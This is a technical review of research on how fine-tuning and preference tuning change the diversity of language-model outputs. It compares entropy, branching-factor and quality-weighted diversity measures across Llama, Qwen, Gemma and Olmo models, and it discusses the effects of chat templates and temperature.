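In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on math, coding, sentence completion and stories, with 100 prompts per task and 100 answers per prompt. To account for answer length, they use *canopy entropy*, which adds up the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step of an answer, including the choice to stop, and averages the sum over answers. They prove that this equals the total entropy of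 the answer's length and content together. A model with fewer options at each step can therefore still have a large space of possible answers if it writes for longer.

Entropy per token fell after tuning in all twelve combinations of model and task. Total entropy also fell in math, coding and sentence completion. In stories it rose by 29% for Gemma, barely changed for Qwen and fell by 64% for Llama. The rise for Gemma depended on the prompt. Base models often stopped early because they treated the prompt as a text to complete. For example, when asked to help an overworked student, the Gemma base model added a remark about partial credit for good ideas. When Cheng and colleagues put five examples in the prompt, total entropy fell after tuning in all twelve cases, though the base models' totals were now inflated because they continued into further questions and answers.

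In base models, longer answers usually had less entropy per token, which suggests repetition. Tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in eleven of the twelve cases, and in nine of twelve with the five examples. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that longer answers from tuned models stay informative, though they acknowledge that entropy doesn't capture factuality. "Informative" here means hard to predict, and an invented detail can be as hard to predict as a true one.

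They also tested how strongly entropy per token is related to semantic diversity, measured as embedding distance between answers. With length controlled, each standard deviation of entropy went with an increase in diversity of 0.69 log-odds for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones. They conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently. But the steeper slope also means that a drop in entropy goes with a larger drop in diversity than in base models, and tuned models have less entropy. The same regression gives tuned models lower baseline diversity at equal entropy and length.

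This study doesn't confirm the aggregation argument. Entropy measures variation between possible answers, so a model that recited the same ten viewpoints word for word every time would have an entropy of zero. The study also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because it compares base models with finished ones. The paper was first titled *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, but its revised title more accurately refers to fine-tuning.

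### Tasks where answers can be combined

Combining several answers into one works only if the answers can be presented together. A reply giving advice can list five options, but one story can't contain four alternative versions of itself, and "heads or tails" doesn't give the result of a coin toss. Lake and colleagues chose questions with several valid answers and left out coding, rewriting and summarisation, so their result covers the kind of tasks where combining answers is easiest.

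Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort tasks by which differences between responses would matter to a user. When a question has one correct answer, responses should not vary. For a math problem, the method may vary but the result should not. Other categories include questions with several correct answers, random choices, design problems, encyclopedia-style questions, creative writing, and advice or opinions. Useful variety means different factual perspectives for encyclopedia-style questions, and differences in elements such as plot and genre for creative writing.

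In a small study, 22 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o answers were meaningfully different. Language models given the definition of a meaningful difference for the relevant category agreed closely with the human majority, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. Correlations were about 0.8 overall for embedding distance and 0.65 for vocabulary measures. On questions with one correct answer, they fell to 0.43 and 0.25 because both measures counted changes of wording that people ignored. Generic requests for diversity led to wrong answers on such questions, with five samples containing about two different answers on average when only one could be right. Jain and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which meaningful differences did not necessarily collapse during alignment, although earlier work had found that token entropy fell.

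A limit on length can also prevent the compensation that Lake and colleagues describe, because a one-sentence answer has little room for other solutions. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models from eight families for climate solutions in a single sentence, with 64 wordings of the prompt and 50 samples of each. They extracted only the relevant key terms, so that a base model's rambling would not count as variety, and sorted them into 48 topics. This design can detect much rarer answers than five samples can, and shows which topics become more or less common after post-training. They report that homogenisation affects how models represent the range of solutions, and that specialised models can preserve a broader range.

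### One balanced answer and a tool that compares samples

Even when one longer answer tells a reader everything that several base-model answers said, a tool that looks for disagreement between samples can miss the uncertainty. Suppose a base model answers a contested question with "yes" three times and "no" twice. Grouping the answers by stance gives an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups, so the tool flags the question as uncertain. If a tuned model explains all five times that the evidence is mixed, the answers form one group and the entropy is zero, the same score as for a question the model reliably answers correctly. The tool misses the doubt stated in each answer because it checks only whether the answers agree. It would also miss an invented study that all five answers repeated.

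*The Alignment Tax* measured how often samples agree in this way, using Qwen3 14B and 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. With ten samples per question at temperature 1, the base model's answers all fell into one cluster for 1% of questions, and the tuned model's did for 28.5%. When all ten answers fall into one cluster, comparing them gives no signal, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

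The base model would not necessarily be better for such a tool. It averaged 9.26 clusters out of a possible 10, so nearly every question looked uncertain. The clusters also depended on shared word pairs, so two wordings of the same answer could count as a disagreement. The tool needs samples that agree when the model can answer correctly and differ when it can't, and high average diversity doesn't guarantee that.

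## Counting only the varied outputs that are good enough

Lake and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings to judge whether the variety Llama 2 lost in tuning was worth keeping. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build the quality check into the diversity measure. Their *effective semantic diversity* is the variety of meaning among outputs that are good enough to use. On this measure, post-trained models are more diverse than their base models, although the same models look much less diverse by embedding distance.

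When researchers measure diversity without checking quality, they still find that tuned models are less varied than base models. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared pairs of base and tuned models on overlap in wording, overlap in meaning and the Vendi score, and the base model was more varied in every pair. So whether tuning raises or lowers measured diversity can depend on whether bad outputs are counted.

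### How the measure works

Shypula and colleagues mostly used programs, because a computer can check a program's quality and meaning by running it. Their prompts give an input format, an example input and a function name, but don't specify what the function should do. For one prompt, for example, the model can write any function that takes a list of entries with four real numbers each. A program is valid if it runs without error and produces some output on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on every test input. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples.

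The score is the share of outputs that are valid multiplied by the share of valid outputs that are distinct. Suppose Models A and B each write 32 programs for a prompt. Only 8 of A's programs are valid, but all 8 do different things, so A scores 8/32, or 0.25. B writes 28 valid programs of 12 distinct kinds and scores 12/32, or 0.375. B scores higher, even though only 43% of its valid programs are distinct, because far more of its programs are valid. If tuning raises one share and lowers the other, the score moves in the direction of whichever share changes by the larger factor.

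Programs can easily count as valid and different here. A function that returns its input unchanged is valid, and one that adds 1 to its input is a different program. But two sorting programs with quite different algorithms count as one, because they return the same list.

For stories, a language model has to judge both quality and difference. In the setup that Shypula and colleagues describe in most detail, GPT-4.1-mini gives each story 1 to 10 points on six criteria, such as plot logic, relevance to the prompt and originality. It also scores pairs of stories for similarity of ideas and themes. After rescaling everything to run from 0 to 1, the researchers combine the scores in two ways. The *soft* version multiplies a pair's dissimilarity by the quality of both stories. If two stories have a quality of 0.8 each and a dissimilarity of 0.5, the pair scores 0.32. The *hard* version gives the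 pair one point if dissimilarity and quality both exceed 0.5, and nothing otherwise. (As printed, the hard formula checks the quality of only one story in the pair, which may be a slip.)

### The programming results

The researchers adapted 108 prompts from competitive programming problems by removing the original task. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt with each of three prompt templates, or 3,456 programs per template. One template had no examples, one had two examples, and one had two examples that describe the function before writing it. The 19 models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, Tulu models made from them by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and Meta's own chat models.

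Shypula and colleagues report effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is large. A positive number means the model on the right of the arrow scored higher, and an asterisk marks a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p above 0.05).

| Comparison | Share valid | Embedding diversity | Effective semantic diversity | Semantic diversity, valid programs only |
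|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base → SFT | +1.37 | −0.42* | +1.36 | – |
| Base → DPO or RL | +1.34 | −2.29 | +1.29 | – |
| SFT → DPO | +0.51* | −1.52 | +0.39* | −0.71* |
| SFT → RL | +3.19 | −2.29 | +2.49 | −3.12 |
| SFT → DPO or RL | +0.97 | −1.86 | +0.77 | −1.31 |

In the second row, preference-tuned models score 2.29 standard deviations lower than base models on embedding diversity but 1.29 higher on effective semantic diversity. Much of the base models' apparent variety came from programs that didn't work. In a separate test across sampling temperatures, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest embedding diversity of the three models compared, but an extremely low share of valid programs.

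But effective diversity rises over the base model even without preference tuning. SFT alone has an effect of +1.36, at least as large as the effect for models that were then trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The cleanest test of preference tuning is the step from SFT to DPO, where effective diversity rises by only 0.39 (p = 0.27).

The large gain from SFT to RL (+2.49) comes from three models, all in the Tulu 3 family, under three templates each. The paper groups these models as "preference-tuned", but they had both DPO and RLVR, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of preferences alone. This experiment gives good evidence that post-training as a whole raises effective diversity on code, but much weaker evidence that learning from preferences does.

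The practical benefit is also hard to judge from the effect sizes, because they compare averages for whole models and templates. An effect of +1.29 means that the gap is large relative to the spread among those averages, but the gap could be two extra kinds of program in 32 samples or ten.

### Repetition among the valid programs

The last column of the table shows the most important control, in which Shypula and colleagues repeated the comparison on valid programs alone. The valid programs from preference-tuned models varied less in what they do than those from SFT models, with an effect of −1.31. Shypula and colleagues attribute the tuned models' higher overall score to their writing many more valid programs. Karouzos and colleagues later looked for the same narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3.

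For this control, Shypula and colleagues measured the share of *pairs* of valid programs that differ. Dividing the number of different programs by the number of valid ones would penalize a model with more valid programs, because it has more chances to repeat itself. Suppose two models both choose at random among 20 equally likely kinds of program. Eight valid samples from one would contain 6.7 kinds on average, so 84% would be distinct, while 28 from the other would contain 15.2 kinds, or 54%. The model that fails more often would look more creative, even though both are equally varied. The share of pairs that differ averages 95% for both. Dividing different programs by valid ones would give Model B 43%, which would exaggerate how narrow it is compared with A.

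The valid-only results also complicate one of the paper's main conclusions, that preference tuning makes programs more alike in form while preserving their variety of content. Over all programs, preference-tuned models show less variety than SFT models in wording (−0.83) and syntactic structure (−1.30). Among valid programs, these differences shrink to −0.05 and −0.32, and either could be due to chance. The difference in content (what the programs do) remains, at −1.31. So among valid programs, preference-tuned models varied the form about as much as SFT models and the content less, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

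The pairwise formula also has a flaw. As defined in the main text, it counts a valid program and an invalid one as a different pair. A model that writes the same valid program 16 times and fails the other 16 times would then score 0.52, because 256 of the 496 pairs mix a valid program with an invalid one. Model A, with eight different valid programs, would score only 0.44. An appendix corrects the formula so that any pair with an invalid output scores zero. The flaw doesn't undermine the code results, since the headline scores use the simple count and the control contains no invalid programs. It would matter to anyone who applied the main-text formula to unfiltered outputs.

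### The story results

On 100 story prompts, the reversal is even larger. Preference-tuned models score 4.58 standard deviations lower than base models on raw diversity and 1.53 higher on effective semantic diversity. Both scores depend on the same judge. The paper lists the raw measure under "neural" diversity, but for stories it is the judge's dissimilarity score, unweighted by quality, rather than an embedding distance.

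The raw scores for Llama 3.1 8B and the models built on it show where the gain arises. These are averages over the three prompt templates, out of 100:

| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT and DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 29 | 51 | 4.0 |

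Effective diversity doubles with SFT and then stays level with DPO. DPO nearly halves the dissimilarity of the stories but raises their quality by half, and the two changes cancel out in the combined score. The larger Tulu 3 models follow a similar pattern.

The results also depend heavily on how much weight quality gets. The effective scores look roughly like the soft version, which counts quality twice, once for each story in a pair. Multiplying average dissimilarity by average quality just once gives the base model about 24, the SFT model 34, the DPO model 28 and the final model 25. This puts the SFT model clearly ahead and the final model about level with the base. If quality gets no weight, the base model scores highest by a wide margin. These are rough calculations from averages, but they show that the choice of formula determines the ranking, and there is no obvious reason to prefer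 one weighting over another.

The average effect across many models is positive, but each of Meta's four chat models has lower average effective diversity than its base model. Their quality scores are suspiciously low, though. The 8B model scores 29, while a Tulu model of the same size scores 89. The prompts may have suited Meta's models badly.

Relying on a single judge is another weakness. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge's scores are harder to interpret than test results and that a model could learn to exploit them. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also a tuned assistant and may give higher scores to the polished style that preference tuning teaches. If so, some of the rise in "quality" from 57 to 88 could reflect a closer match to that style.

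Human raters wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which people often confused quality with variety when they rated diversity. The paper also had a language model choose the more diverse of two sets of sentences about the same concepts, and its choices matched people's 80.6% of the time. That is fairly good agreement, but on a much easier task than comparing stories. The paper found that measures based on wording often fail on low-quality text, while measures based on content stay reliable. A base model's odd stories may therefore really differ in content, but it is unclear how many of them anyone would want.

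### Where to set the quality bar

In the example of the two models, the threshold changes which one counts as more diverse. With no threshold, A's 24 broken programs count as 24 more kinds, and A leads B by 32/32 to 16/32. When programs must run, B leads by 12 kinds to 8. If they must also do something non-trivial, and six of A's programs and five of B's kinds pass, A leads again. A stricter threshold favours whichever model has more distinct outputs above it, which is not necessarily the tuned model.

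Shypula and colleagues tested a stricter standard for code. They required every program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers and added this requirement to the prompts. The reversal remained, with post-trained models scoring 1.27 standard deviations higher than base models on effective diversity, and preference-tuned models scoring 1.04 standard deviations higher than SFT models.

Smaller tests on prose, with ten prompts for each kind of writing, gave a more mixed result for the step from SFT to preference tuning:

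| Kind of writing | No weight for quality | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −2.38 | +0.62 | +0.58 |
| Arguments | −1.90 | +0.49 | +0.41 |
| Brainstorming | −1.64 | +0.15* | −0.02* |

Post-trained models outperformed base models on all three kinds of writing and in both versions. Preference tuning had a modest advantage over SFT for stories and arguments and none for brainstorming, which is probably the task where users most want different ideas.

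Other researchers set the quality threshold differently. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses three quality checks and considered only thresholds of two-thirds and one, because anything lower would accept a story that failed two of the three. It chose two-thirds after trying both on validation data. That choice is sensible for training a story writer, but there is no special reason to use it when judging whether tuning narrows models in general. Jain and colleagues argue that the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may come from defining both without regard to the task. A wild premise, for example, may be a fault in a news summary but exactly what a brainstorm is meant to produce.

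Studies may also disagree about the effect of model size because only some of them account for quality. Springer and colleagues found less variety in larger tuned models. They asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time", labelled the content of each story and computed the entropy of the labels. In the ten-prompt story test by Shypula and colleagues, larger models were also slightly less varied before weighting for quality (−0.20), but more varied after it (+0.47 soft, +0.41 hard). These findings can both be true because the entropy measure counts a dull or broken story the same as a good one.

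### How many samples to draw

The ranking of A and B also depends on the number of samples, here 32. If A keeps producing one new kind of valid program every four attempts and B never finds a thirteenth kind, both have 12 kinds at 48 samples. At 96 samples, A has 24 kinds and B still has 12. B does better with very few samples, because in four attempts it produces three or four valid programs with few repeats, while A produces one on average.

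The larger base models in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* showed a similar crossover. Shypula and colleagues didn't test for one, and they leave the question of which models run out of new programs soonest to future work. The answer also matters for their finding that small models, down to 500 million parameters, produce the most distinct programs per parameter, because that result is for 32 samples and might not hold for 3,000.

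The simple count can't be compared across sample sizes either. If a model can produce only a limited number of kinds of output, the number of kinds stops growing while the number of samples keeps rising, so the score falls towards zero. Under the corrected formula, the pairwise score instead approaches the probability that two random outputs are valid and different. This makes it more stable, but rare kinds barely affect it. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and a new answer the other 10% of the time has a pairwise score of only 0.19, however many new answers it eventually produces.

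The realistic budget depends on how much work it takes to check the outputs. Someone who reads every draft will probably prefer B, but someone with an automatic test can draw hundreds of samples from A and discard the failures. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* uses the second approach to simulate speakers. A base model generates the candidates, a tuned model selects among them, and diversity stays close to the base model's.

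*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, by Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, reports quality and diversity as separate numbers, which avoids having to weigh one against the other. In the example, model A would score 25% valid and 100% distinct, and model B would score 88% valid and 43% distinct.

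## How far tuning concentrates the next-token probabilities

The measured diversity of finished outputs depends on the number of samples, the judge and the quality threshold. Measuring a model's token probabilities directly avoids most of these choices. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. The tuned models they tested had far fewer plausible next tokens than the base models, especially in the first few words of an answer.

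### Defining and estimating the branching factor

The entropy of a next-token distribution is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely tokens that would be just as uncertain. Four tokens with a probability of 25% each give 4. If one token has 97% and three others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2, although there are still four tokens. For whole answers, the branching factor is

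B = exp(H / N)

where H is the total entropy of the model's answers to a prompt and N is the answer length in tokens.

Small differences in branching factor compound quickly. Over 20 tokens, a factor of 3 allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, effective continuations, while a factor of 1.2 allows about 38. At a factor of 1.2, it takes about 120 tokens to reach 3.5 billion, which is why Cheng and colleagues added up entropy over whole answers.

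Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1, because there are too many possible answers to list. For short answers, they computed the entropy of the full set of candidate tokens at each step. For long answers, they used an estimate that takes less computation, the average of −log p over the sampled tokens, where p is each token's probability. At each step, the expected value of −log p equals the entropy, and the random deviations average out over a long text. In their tests, the estimate became reliable within about 20 tokens.

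The numbers are better for comparing models than as absolute values. Fifty samples miss many rare paths, so the estimates are too low. The researchers also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If one token has 90% and ten others have 1% each, the full distribution has a branching factor of 1.7, but only the first token survives the cut and the factor falls to 1. Tuned models probably have many steps like this, so the estimates miss some of the options these models still have.

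### Base and tuned Llama models

The main comparison covers base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news articles, stories, writing that must avoid certain words, and continuations of random strings. Overall, the tuned models' branching factors were 2 to 5 times lower. At the start of an answer, they could be ten times lower, at about 1.2 compared with 12 for a base model. Over the first five tokens, those values give about 2.5 effective openings for the tuned model and 250,000 for the base model. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

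The branching factor also usually falls as an answer goes on, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a random string with no topic. To test whether the model's own earlier text causes this, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added more of its own text. Base and tuned models both showed this pattern, but the branching factor stayed lower in the tuned models and fell again faster.

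Part of the narrowing comes from a model conditioning on what it has already written, not from tuning. This skews comparisons of averages between models that write answers of different lengths, because longer answers have more tokens at later positions, where the probabilities are more concentrated. Comparing models at the same position in the text avoids this problem, and the tuned models are still narrower.

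The size of the gap also depends on the prompt and sampling settings. On science and math questions, with five worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model had a branching factor of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the tuned model. The prompt and temperature had already removed most of the base model's options for the next token.

A model can have many options at each step and still produce similar answers, as in the earlier example of stories that all end with a wedding party. Answers can also differ when the branching factor is low. If a model gives 99% probability to one token and 1% to another that leads to a completely different story, the branching factor at that step is only 1.06. When Yang and colleagues compared the branching factor with the share of distinct n-grams in the outputs, the correlation was strongly positive for some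 models and tasks, strongly negative for others and absent for the rest.

### Nudging a base model

One explanation for the narrow start is that tuning mostly teaches a model to open like an assistant, with words such as "Sure", and that the base model would already continue predictably from such an opening. Yang and colleagues tested this with a method called nudging. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model wrote the answers, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model supplied one word before the base model continued. Because the tuned model was much smaller, any effect probably came from its style rather than greater ability.

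Most of the nudges came early in the answer, and the branching factor then fell quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. This suggests that the base model could already produce narrow, assistant-like continuations and needed only a few words to start them. Lake and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by prompting a base model to imitate a chat model. However, the nudges replaced the base model's choices where it was most uncertain, so some of the fall may come from removing those choices rather than from the assistant style. Nudging with equally long openings in another style would help separate the two effects.

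Nudging also doesn't show whether the tuned model can still produce the base model's other outputs, because the base model generated most of the text. Tuning may have changed little except the probability of each opening, in which case a different opening would bring back the old variety. Or it may also have changed what follows the other openings, so that a different opening would help only briefly. When janus edited text-davinci-002's replies, the model usually drifted back to its original ending, which looks more like the second case. A better test is to keep the tuned model's weights fixed and change the format of the prompt.

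### Chat templates

Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed format, the *chat template*, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Researchers usually prompt tuned models in this template and base models in plain text. Yang and colleagues did so, so their gap of 2 to 5 times combines the effects of the weights and the format.

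Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured the format's effect by prompting the same tuned models with and without the template. They used five models and nine tasks, at temperature 1. On six of the tasks they measured the embedding distance between ten answers to each prompt. These are the scores for finishing short everyday stories:

| Model | Full template | Bare instruction |
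|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Across all tasks, the bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. The exceptions included Qwen's book recommendations and Llama's sentences built from given words. The Tulu model had been through SFT but not preference tuning, so a template can reduce variety without preference training.

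The special markers were only part of the cause. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless markers but kept the layout, diversity rose only modestly. Plain "user" and "assistant" labels gave more diversity than either kind of marker, but still less than the bare instruction. Anything that looks like a conversation seems to trigger the less diverse behaviour.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found a similar effect when they asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers called time a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

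These results show that tuned models can still produce outputs they rarely give in the usual format. Some of the extra variety may not be useful, because neither study applied a quality threshold when measuring diversity. A tuned model without its template may ramble or continue the instruction instead of following it. When Kwon and Zou gave models short, topic-free prompts without templates, the share of outputs that got stuck repeating a phrase ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

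Yun and colleagues separately measured how removing the template affects quality, using a small Llama model that they fine-tuned themselves. Without the template, the model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 39% to 24%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%, but its score on a coding test rose from 16% to 30%. They also fine-tuned a version on plain instructions from the start. Its answers were roughly as varied as the first model's were without the template, and it scored 44% in math. The first model's lost math accuracy therefore came mainly from using a format that it had not trained on, and templates may not be necessary for good answers. But this experiment used only SFT, and preference tuning might have made the plain-text version's answers less varied anyway.

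#### The gap with matching prompts

Testing whether the template explains the whole difference between base and tuned models requires three conditions: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with its template. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) ran all three on five pairs of models, drawing 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. To keep the base models on task, they started every story with the first 20 tokens of a human-written one.

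Given identical plain-text prompts, the tuned models still produced less varied output than the base models on every diversity measure. Adding the template reduced variety further in nearly every case, so both the tuned weights and the template contribute to the loss. The human-written openings differed from story to story, which added some variety in all three conditions and may have made the gaps look smaller.

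The template also makes it harder to tell how much of the narrowing each training stage causes. In one open training pipeline, Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor for stories fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after SFT, and then to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. Preference tuning accounts for only about a tenth of the total fall. But the step from base model to SFT probably also includes the switch from plain text to a template, while the later steps change only the weights.

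The relative effects of SFT and DPO also depend on the measure. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Yang and colleagues attribute a 42% drop in branching factor to SFT and a 21% drop to DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 26% against 15% for SFT. Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model, but they measured how well its stories covered the range of human ones, and DPO had a much stronger effect than SFT. SFT may remove more of the options at each step while DPO removes more of the differences between finished stories, but the two studies also used different prompts, which could explain some of the disagreement.

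### Raising the temperature

If tuning has sharpened the probabilities, the obvious remedy is to flatten them again with a higher temperature. This works poorly when one token has almost all the probability. Suppose a tuned model gives 98.9% to its favourite token and 1% to a good alternative. The remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens that would make no sense. At different temperatures, the probabilities are:

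| Temperature | Favourite | Good alternative | All senseless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 96.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 79.1% | 3.7% | 17.2% |
| 2.0 | 23.4% | 2.3% | 74.3% |

As the temperature rises, the probability of the good alternative never reaches 4%. At first the most likely token has nearly all the probability, and then the senseless tokens together have most of it because there are so many of them. This fits what janus saw when raising the temperature of text-davinci-002.

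Cutting off unlikely tokens doesn't solve the problem in this example. At a temperature of 1.2, top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the senseless tokens but also the good alternative, because the most likely token alone has more than 90% of the probability. At 1.5, the two sensible tokens together have only 83%, so the same setting also keeps thousands of senseless ones.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse the same problem mathematically in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, using two measures. *Precision* is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible as real text, and *recall* is the share of real text that the model's outputs cover. In their simplified case, a model gives too little probability to some valid tokens at one position in a text, and a little probability to invalid tokens at another. A higher temperature corrects the first mistake but worsens the second.

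Precision therefore falls as the temperature rises. Recall often rises at first, then falls below its value at temperature 1. The decline is steep because only a small fraction of possible token sequences is acceptable text. If 20 of 100 tokens are valid at each step, a completely flat distribution produces a valid ten-token sequence about once in ten million attempts. Verine and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn broad coverage in training before temperature can adjust that coverage.

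#### Measured trade-offs

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on translation and summarisation. Diversity generally rose with temperature, while quality stayed fairly stable up to about 1.0 and then fell sharply. In most settings, they got a better trade-off between diversity and quality by joining the lower layers of the tuned model to the upper layers of the base model.

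A model can match a target level of entropy without producing the right kind of variety. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data. At that temperature, its text was less plausible than the training data, as measured by precision and by the probability a separate language model assigned to it.

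The chat template further weakens the effect of temperature. In experiments by Yun and colleagues, raising the temperature increased variety much less with the template than without it. Changing the context can increase variety as much as a large rise in temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models think in several languages before answering. At temperature 1.0, this gave about as much variety as thinking in English did at 2.0.

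In math, a single badly chosen token can spoil an answer. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, give an example in which a tuned Llama model calculates the price of a pair of cleats and gets the right total if its next token is "20" but the wrong one if it samples "30". They trained a small classifier to spot such positions, and the model then took its most likely token there and sampled at a high temperature elsewhere. To compare methods, they plotted accuracy against the variety of wording among correct answers at many temperatures and measured the area under the curve. On grade-school problems, the area was 0.42 for their method, 0.38 for the best standard methods and 0.32 for top-p sampling. Much of the damage from high temperatures therefore comes from particular positions, and a single temperature can't be low at those positions and high elsewhere.

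Tuned models do tolerate higher temperatures better than base models. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on science and math questions under a cautious setting, with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, and under a looser one, with temperature 1.0 and no cut-off:

| Model | Cautious setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
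| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The two 70B models were about equally accurate under the cautious setting, so the base model's larger drop isn't due to a general lack of ability. The paper describes losses under 10% as typical of tuned models, but the tuned 8B model lost a fifth of its accuracy. Because tuned models often lose less accuracy, comparing both versions at the same temperature can understate how much variety the tuned model can produce. A fairer test of temperature as a remedy would raise it separately for each model until their answers were equally good, and then compare their variety.

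## Where variety is lost across the Olmo 3 training stages

As the OLMo 2 results showed, studies disagree about whether SFT or DPO reduces variety more. Explaining the disagreement requires models that went through the same stages with different data. Karouzos and colleagues used the Olmo 3 family, comparing 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks. Each checkpoint had 7 billion parameters, and all descended from one base model. In both lines that included SFT, more than half of the loss in variety occurred before preference tuning began.

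### Three lines from one base model

*Think* models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data contain about 2.3 million examples. To create them, Ettinger and colleagues relied mainly on two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B for most math, code and science prompts and DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety. Many prompts appear up to 16 times with different answers, but those answers usually come from the same teacher, so their variety is usually limited to what one model produces.

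The DPO stage used about 200,000 pairs of answers, with the preferred answer in each pair coming from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody judged the individual pairs, so this stage doesn't test the effect of human taste. The final reinforcement-learning stage used about 105,000 prompts. It is usually labelled RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), although a judge model gave the reward for general chat.

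*Instruct* models answer directly. They start from Think's SFT checkpoint and get a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning text. These examples come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Instruct's DPO data add longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, and they favour concise answers.

The six *RL-Zero* models, which skip SFT and DPO, differ in what their training rewarded: math, code, precise instruction-following or a mixture.

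Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, using 500 prompts for most tasks. They deleted Think's reasoning text before scoring, so the results cover only final answers, and a model that reached the same answer by 16 different routes would look uniform.

### The loss at each stage

These are the changes in semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's score and averaged over the 15 tasks:

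| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers, out of 16, to 1.8.

The finished Think model has 62% less variety than the base model, but preference tuning (DPO) removed only 4 points. Comparing only those two models could easily lead someone to blame preference tuning for the loss. DPO removed little partly because SFT had left little to lose, but it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% in Think against 37% in Instruct.

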